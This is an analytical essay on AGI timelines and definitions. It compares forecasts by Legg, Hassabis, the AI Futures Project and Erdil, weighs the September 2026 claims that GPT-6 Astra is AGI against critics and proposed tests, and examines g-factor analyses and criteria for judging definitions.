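The odds are weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than they appear, because both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. Marcus risks $2,000 and Brundage $20,000, so on money alone Brundage should accept only if he thinks his chance of winning exceeds 20,000/22,000, or 91%. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. On related questions, Metaculus forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030 and 90% that it would convert proofs. Their doubts were mostly about the bet's deadline rather than whether AI could ever do the tasks.

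### "All tasks" and "all jobs"

Even experts give very different dates when the wording of a question changes. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that are better than humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second date is 69 years later, even though machines that are better at every task should be able to do every job, because jobs consist of tasks.

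The survey asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone employed them. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires employers to use the technology, but that doesn't account for the gap between the forecasts for "every occupation" and "every task", because the question didn't depend on adoption. The wording probably caused much of the gap. People who read "every occupation" may picture a surgeon or a priest, while "every task" may make them think of something smaller.

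A similar survey a year earlier had produced medians of 2060 and 2164, so the two dates moved 13 and 48 years closer. Asking about the same milestone in different ways also shifted answers by 10 to 15 years. The researchers gave these estimates before reasoning models existed, so the numbers are now out of date.

### Late-2026 forecasts and their targets

A review by Sarma and colleagues lists eight targets that forecasters use for AGI. A system might have to do most economically valuable work, outperform people at every task, match the best experts at virtually all mental tasks, or match a well-educated adult. Other targets require it to pursue its own goals, automate AI research, automate science generally, or transform the economy. The review also separates the date when a capability first exists, perhaps inside one company, from the dates when people use it widely and when it changes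 society. American factories, for example, took two to four decades to become more productive after they began to adopt electricity. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

The forecasts below come from late 2026. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports Legg's, and Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports Hassabis's. The AI Futures Project published its own in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). The forecasts by the researcher Ege Erdil come from Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026).

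| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI, which can do the mental tasks that people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years from October 2026 |
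| Erdil | An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, produces a system better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Forecasters disagree about speed only when they give different probabilities to the same event. Legg and Hassabis don't clearly disagree, because both would be right if AI reached typical human ability in 2027 and the full range of human ability in 2029. Erdil's forecast of 2040 doesn't contradict Hassabis's either, because a system could have every human mental ability long before machines do all human work.

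Erdil and the AI Futures Project seem to disagree about speed. Both forecasts concern AI that is better than top experts, and Erdil gives it a lower probability despite allowing an extra year. The size of the disagreement is uncertain because Erdil's 20% covers only systems that result from an intelligence explosion, and Erdil's probability of AI surpassing top experts by any route could be higher.

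A forecaster can also change the expected date while keeping the same target. Until November, even the AI Futures Project forecaster with the earliest date gave only a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace the best AI researchers before 2029. All the forecasters in the update now expect it in 2027, mainly because they estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Earlier in 2026, Hassabis had said three to five years, according to Kanchwala, although other outlets report different figures.

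Experts can disagree greatly about how fast AI will progress even when nobody can reinterpret the target. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of them put it at about 81% or higher, and another quarter at about 30% or lower. The following year, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of these problems.

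Investors make an indirect forecast that needs no definition of AGI. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of expected growth should raise real interest rates, which exclude inflation, by about one point. If investors expected AI to produce 10% growth, real rates would be near 10%, but they are far below that. This forecast is about the economy, so investors could agree with Legg about minimal AGI and still expect companies to adopt it slowly.

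### Hassabis's 1911 test

Hassabis has also proposed a test for AGI, which he calls the Einstein Test. Researchers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. Physicists could grade the result against the known theory, which the system could not have memorised from its training data.

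The test would be hard to carry out. A single later textbook among millions of training documents could give the answer away, and so could a researcher's hints about which problem to work on. Far less text survives from before 1911 than companies use to train current models, so a failure might reflect a shortage of data rather than a lack of ability. The system would also have a head start, because in 1907 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration have equivalent effects.

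A test that requires a system to derive general relativity compares it with essentially one person, Einstein. Passing would be very strong evidence of scientific creativity, but almost everyone with general intelligence would fail, so the test is much too hard for minimal AGI. It is also too narrow to establish the full range of human abilities, because a system that passed might still be unable to follow a film or learn an office job.

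### Why nobody has a track record

Precise criteria make it possible to score a forecast, but they don't make the forecaster reliable. Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecast of AGI's arrival has come true yet, so nobody has a record of predicting it correctly. One analysis of 95 earlier predictions found that experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from those in predictions that had already failed. Forecasters who are accurate about next year's benchmark scores may be poor at predicting an unprecedented event, and AI researchers often have no training in forecasting. A rich trader can easily distort a small prediction market, and bettors have little reason to tie up money for decades.

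The review recommends more forecasts about intermediate milestones, which produce a track record. It also recommends conditional forecasts, such as how the expected date would change under a different investment policy, because they are more useful to people making decisions. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of shorter-term predictions about AI in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a good reason to give somewhat more weight to the earlier dates in the table, though 18 months of fast progress is a short record for judging a forecast for 2040.

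## The claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and the case against any single threshold

Some people think AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might one day date the arrival of AGI to this model. Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived.

### What Brockman and Huang said

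Brockman's first statement came in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said "we're into the AGI era now" and guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. At the launch briefing he was a little more specific about when AGI arrived, saying "I think it might be about this model" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). His strongest sentence, "For me personally, I do think we're there", is in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. AGI Society attributes that sentence to the Stratechery interview, but the transcript doesn't contain it.

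Brockman presented this as a personal view. He left it "up to the reader to decide" whether Astra qualified, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", a remark Siegler repeats in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He is therefore claiming that some model released around September 2026 crosses a line that each person draws for themselves, which is hard to refute because anyone who disagrees may have drawn the line somewhere else.

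Huang wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", adding that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) explains that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". It was Huang's second such announcement of the year. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot (2026). Since AGI could have arrived only once, he must have used the term loosely in at least one of the announcements.

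Neither man named a test, and reporters supplied the definition themselves. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) used the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work. The Next Web reported that Brockman was using OpenAI's other wording, "generally smarter than humans". The choice matters because a model could be smarter than most people in conversation and still be unable to do most jobs.

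Brockman comes closest to making an argument when he discusses computer use, the ability to operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that he saw it as a possible start of the AGI era. He told Stratechery that AI had been stuck in a "connector era", in which programmers had to write a special link to each application before a model could use it. A model that can use any program can at least attempt almost any desk job. This is a good reason to think that Astra is more general than earlier models, but being able to use a program doesn't make a model competent at the work, just as a person who can open accounting software may not be able to do the accounts.

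### How Astra compares with the proposed tests

AGI Society responded to the two claims by comparing Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. Its list includes Turing's imitation game, the coffee test, Atari games, robots, self-driving cars, automated scientific discovery and current benchmarks. It also includes a "universal" intelligence test by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, in which a computer generates new interactive environments and adapts them to systems of any speed or ability.

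Astra's best results are on recent tests that a model can take on a computer. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. OSWorld is the most relevant to Brockman's argument because it tests computer use. Astra missed more than a quarter of the available marks on it, but the score alone doesn't show whether an office worker would do better.

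For two of the older tests, the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, AGI Society cites evidence from earlier GPT models instead of a result for Astra. That is weak evidence that Astra would pass the imitation game, because training a newer model to admit that it is an AI can make it worse at the test.

A deeper problem with the Lovelace Test is that its result depends on what counts as design. A system passes if it creates something that its designers can't account for through its design. Nobody can trace in detail how a large language model arrives at a particular poem, so on one reading nearly every model passes, though perhaps none does if "design" includes training on billions of human sentences. The test's inventors published it in 2001 and probably had in mind programs with handwritten rules.

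AGI Society also notes that nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. Some tests on its list need a body, so Astra could not take the coffee test unless someone connected it to a robot. Untested abilities are not failures, but they weaken a claim to generality more than they would weaken a claim to be good at mathematics, because a claim to generality depends on the breadth of the evidence.

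AGI Society cautions against crediting Astra with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, because a more capable internal model generated it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do, but not of what Astra can do by itself. If several systems each have a different ability, it doesn't follow that any one of them is general.

### The case that AGI already exists

The best argument that AGI is here predates Astra. In their 2023 *Noema* essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig pointed out that the language models of the time could do many things they had not been directly trained to do, across a wide range of topics, tasks and languages. They compared these models to ENIAC, the computer completed in 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but historians still count it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because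 it could work on a wide range of problems.

Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas has since described language as an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. Evidence from people seems to contradict this. Brain damage can leave a person unable to speak or understand words but still able to play chess or compose music, so in humans language is separate from much of the rest of thinking. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation. They can also use other software for tasks they do poorly, such as running a program to do arithmetic.

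Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made the related argument in a February 2026 comment in *Nature* that current models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards, including Turing's. They wrote that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field, or a mind that works like a human one. No person is perfect or has mastered every field, yet people still count as generally intelligent. Critics who disqualify a model for one strange mistake are therefore holding it to a standard they wouldn't apply to a person.

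This is a strong argument, and the evidence for it has grown. Since they wrote, Astra has learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median person needs. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI's staff had spent much of the year writing instructions to show models the right way to do various jobs, and that some of these now make Astra's work worse because it finds better methods on its own. That is an anecdote from an interested party, but one would expect something like it from a more general system.

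But this argument, the strongest case that AGI exists, proves more than Brockman or Huang needs and gives little support to the claim that AGI began in September 2026. If breadth is enough, AGI arrived in 2023 or earlier. If a system also has to be reliable or autonomous, the essay and the *Nature* comment no longer settle the matter, and someone has to measure those qualities.

### Four replies

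Marcus accepted on launch day that Astra was a genuine advance. He has argued for years that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world, and he was pleased to see Astra write such models while solving ARC-AGI-3's games. He questioned how robust this ability was, and expected Astra to do best in "verifiable domains", where a computer can check the answer, and much worse on open-ended real-world tasks. He also noted that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had early access to the model. He was blunter after Huang's post, and Forrester quotes him calling it "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

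Astra's scores in mathematics and on tests of paid work fit Marcus's prediction fairly well, though Astra also did poorly at some office work that a program can check. His reply is about how well Astra performs, so it counts against calling Astra AGI under a definition that requires reliable work. It doesn't address the argument from breadth, so someone could accept all his criticisms and still call Astra an unreliable AGI.

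Joscha Bach objects to how much computing power models use as well as how much they have to read. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need vast computing power to answer the simplest query. It would be "much more compact than us" and would still learn and reason much better. This is a reasonable description of an ideal system, but it is too strict as a condition for AGI because it requires a system to surpass people, so no person would meet it. A fairer version would require a system to learn from about as much experience as a person has. Current models would probably fail that too, since they read far more text than anyone could in a lifetime. But a company trains a model once and then runs many copies of it, so the training cost per user may be small.

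Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, says that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. That doesn't count against its being an AGI, since a system that could do everything Goertzel can would match a leading AI researcher, which is far above the usual threshold. But his remark covers only what he has seen Astra do, and it leaves open how much of his own work Astra can't do. He thinks creativity is what's missing. According to Fried, Astra helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, but helping with a result is weaker evidence of creativity than having the idea for it.

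The other common complaint is that current models do most of their learning before release. In the Stratechery interview, the interviewer suggested that AGI might mean a model that keeps learning from experience. Brockman answered that the important thing is for a system to adapt to its user, and that whether it stores memories in its weights or in a written "scratchpad" is a detail. He added that the scratchpad had worked far better than anyone expected. His answer addresses recall better than it addresses improvement with practice, and the AGI score's memory tests have the same limitation.

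Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told the Australian magazine Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. If he is right, Astra would fail the search phase of Shane Legg's test for minimal AGI. But Walsh didn't name such a task, and his prediction doesn't count against the claim that Astra is AGI until someone finds one.

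### Why there may be no single threshold

Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney doubts that anyone can settle the question. In the same article, she says she doesn't believe Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it against. That objection applies equally to the claim that Astra is *not* AGI, so it supports suspending judgement more than answering "no".

It is hard to set one threshold partly because people can't be ranked on a single scale of ability. An interpreter may speak six languages and be unable to do algebra, while an engineer speaks one language and designs bridges, and neither is simply more intelligent. A model that is better than the interpreter at algebra but worse at interpreting is neither above nor below the interpreter overall, and the same is true of almost any comparison between a model and a person when both have uneven abilities. Setting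 a single threshold therefore requires deciding how much weight to give each ability. Johnson points out that the Charter does this by counting only economically valuable work, which leaves out much of what people do when they care for someone or make an ethical judgement.

Majumdar goes further and denies that people are general in any formal sense. Human abilities suit the conditions people live in, and people routinely fail at tasks that are trivial for a machine, such as long sums. Majumdar therefore calls "human-level intelligence" a sociological comparison rather than a definition. That seems correct, but such comparisons can still be useful. A driving test, for example, compares learners with what society expects of a competent driver, and it is useful even though drivers vary.

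Majumdar also proves that no computer program can decide correctly, for every possible system, whether that system is an AGI. The proof resembles Rice's theorem in computer science, which rules out a perfect checker for any non-trivial property of what programs do. People can still test systems for generality, just as they test chess engines even though no program can infallibly recognise every working one. They can give a system a random sample of tasks and state how confident they are in the result. However, the proof does rule out a system that infallibly certifies its own generality as it improves itself.

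Other critics want researchers to stop aiming at AGI. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the term creates an illusion of agreement and hides choices about values, and that researchers should state specific goals instead. If a hospital's goal is to miss fewer tumours, for example, its doctors can debate whether that is the right goal, whereas "build AGI" is too vague to debate. This is good advice for choosing research projects, but it doesn't help much with the question of what happens when one system can do most things.

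In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no threshold of ability will bring sudden effects. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear explosion, which was unmistakable and changed what a country could do. A company that declares AGI has the same model as the day before, and businesses will still need years to work out how to use it. If AGI were instead defined by its economic effects, people could recognise it only long afterwards.

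Some people who build AI now say similar things. Brockman told reporters that he once expected AGI to arrive in a single big moment, but that it had instead come in bits and pieces. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, and says his company talks more about a continuous ramp. Walsh agrees with Altman about the term, but says it matters to OpenAI because the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

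Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against the idea that AGI will arrive on a particular date. It is weaker against a narrower threshold such as automated AI research, which could speed up later progress, although AI may take over that research one part at a time.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replies differently, arguing that AGI can be a real destination even if its border is vague. Someone driving from Lyon to Paris can't say which house is the first one in the city, and two maps may draw the boundary in different places, but the driver can still tell when they are in Lyon and when they are beside the Seine. Similarly, a pocket calculator is clearly not AGI, and a system that met every definition in use clearly would be. The vagueness makes it pointless to argue about the exact day AGI arrives, but it isn't a reason to stop preparing for it.

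Irving's reply seems right, and it also shows what is wrong with the September claims. Astra meets some serious definitions of AGI but not others, and a plain "yes" or "no" tells people least in such borderline cases.

### Can one number describe a model's ability?

A single threshold would be easier to defend if all mental abilities rose and fell together, because one number could then represent them all. Psychologists' g factor is based on roughly this idea. David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute applied it to language models in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, using 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks.

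Krakauer's method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models. If every pair of *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, this first component accounts for a share

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

of the variation. With four tests and a correlation of 0.9, the share is 92.5%. If the tests were unrelated, it would be 25%.

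For the 19 models tested on all five common benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with the usual 40–60% in tests of people. Krakauer then divided the models by release date and analysed four benchmarks in each period.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
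| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with the first reasoning models, and Krakauer suggests that models have been specialising since then. A second component appears to separate tests of long reasoning from tests of broad recall. This is plausible, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish it. Even if four models had unrelated scores on four tests, the first component would explain around 60% of the variance by chance.

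The high figures for earlier periods are also less impressive than they look. Suppose a school tested children aged 5 to 15 together. Reading and arithmetic scores would correlate strongly, mainly because older children are better at both. Newer models are likewise better than older ones at nearly everything. Krakauer lists this as a reason for caution, along with the overlap in the text models learn from and the fact that companies train them with the same benchmarks in mind. In a larger study of 591 models, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac put the general factor's share at about 66%. They proposed calling it "artificial general achievement" because the benchmarks mostly seemed to measure acquired knowledge.

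Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses one number for a more practical purpose, which is to compare models that have taken different tests. It estimates an ability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α* for each benchmark. The model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

With *α* = 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and one two units above it should score 88%. The method also estimates difficulty, so testers can replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one and keep the same scale. But it assumes that one ability explains every score, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at reading screens gets a middling *C*, which is a bad predictor of both results.

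Numbers like these are useful for ranking models and following trends, but they can't show where AGI begins. A correlation shows whether scores move together, not how high they are. If every model read clocks at most half as well as people do, but better models were always better at it, clock reading would correlate strongly with the general factor even though every model was far below human level.

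The scale would also describe people poorly. A typical adult reads clocks almost without error but can't solve any problems in research mathematics. If clock reading is a hard benchmark for models, no value of *C* describes that person, so the index has no natural point to label "human". So even a strong general factor among models doesn't provide a threshold for AGI.

### Judging the claim by explicit criteria

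If nobody can find the correct definition, people can at least check whether a definition is good enough to settle a public claim. Aguilera Briones proposed a method for this in June 2026. An evaluator rates a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- Operationalizability means that competent people could turn the definition into a test and agree on the result.
- Generality means that the definition requires breadth, and that nobody can change the list of tasks after seeing how a model did.
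- Explicitness on autonomy means that the definition states whether a system has to act on its own. Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
- The reference standard is the group or level that a system has to match, and it must be precise enough to test.
- Procedural stability means that the threshold keeps its meaning over time.

Aguilera Briones doesn't add up the ratings because a total would hide the differences the method is meant to expose. The table lists the published ratings for five kinds of definition.

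| Criterion | Better than people at many tasks | OpenAI's Charter | DeepMind's levels | AGI score | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operationalizability | Partial | Partial | Partial | High | High |
| Generality | Low | Partial | High | High | High |
| Explicitness on autonomy | Low | Partial | High | Partial | Partial |
| Reference standard | Low | Partial | Partial | High | High |
| Procedural stability | Low | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

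Some of these ratings are debatable. Aguilera Briones marks the Charter down for not stating its position on autonomy, although the Charter says "highly autonomous". The "partial" rating may still be fair, because the Charter doesn't say how autonomous. The AGI score's "high" rating for its reference standard looks generous, since its "well-educated adult" is a different person from one task to the next. Ratings by several independent people would be more trustworthy, and Aguilera Briones says this still has to be done.

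Huang's post contains nothing an evaluator could rate, and Aguilera Briones excludes statements that use the term without any measurable content. Brockman's claim depends on which definition the listener supplies. The Charter's definition is partial on every point. If the listener instead uses "generally smarter than humans", the claim belongs in the first column, because that phrase doesn't specify any tasks, group of humans or position on autonomy.

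Another way to use the method is to take each kind of definition in turn and see whether the evidence on Astra satisfies it.

| Definition | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Better than people at many tasks | Near-perfect scores in mathematics and strong ones in several other fields | AGI, for anyone who accepts those tasks as broad enough |
| OpenAI's Charter | 41.4% on a strict test of office administration, and no trial of whole jobs | Not shown |
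| DeepMind's levels | No percentiles across a broad set of tasks | At least Emerging AGI; Competent AGI not shown |
| AGI score | No official score, and no delayed memory tests | Not shown |
| ARC-AGI | Fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels | One major objection removed, though ARC Prize does not call it AGI |

The last row has changed most. In the older evidence that Aguilera Briones used, the best competition entry had solved only 24% of the ARC-AGI puzzles, which was one of the clearest reasons to reject such a claim. The other "no" verdicts are now based more on missing measurements than on known failures.

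Supporters of the September claims could reply that the stricter definitions use the wrong threshold. If a system already does much of what an educated adult is paid to do, it may seem perverse to deny that it is AGI because it fails a memory test. Aguilera Briones treats this as a legitimate argument, but one about which definition people should adopt. Those who make it should do so openly and disclose what they stand to gain.

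For that reason, the method also includes an audit of who controls the definition, which produces a description rather than a score. The evaluator records who wrote the definition, who profits if a system is judged to be AGI, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule.

The checks on the Astra claim are weak. OpenAI wrote both of the definitions that reporters used, and it can reword them. It is preparing to go public, and part of Amazon's investment reportedly depends on OpenAI either doing so or reaching AGI. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sells it chips. Nobody certified the result. ARC Prize independently checked one benchmark, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for AGI was not there yet. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme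 caution, The Next Web reports. The essay doesn't contradict Huang, because a system could be AGI and also be a reason to slow down, but it shows that Pachocki drew a different lesson from Astra.

An absurd definition of AGI can rate highly under this method on everything except generality. For example, someone could define AGI as scoring 90% without help on a fixed, published set of chess puzzles where the average club player scores 60%. Clear criteria make a claim checkable, but they don't show that the definition captures what people care about.

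The right definition also depends on how people will use the answer. Aguilera Briones designed the criteria for settling public claims, where a wrong "yes" could move money or trigger a law. A government deciding when to inspect a laboratory might prefer a vaguer and lower threshold, because inspecting too early does much less harm than inspecting too late. The same government could reasonably treat Astra as AGI when planning inspections but not in a contract.
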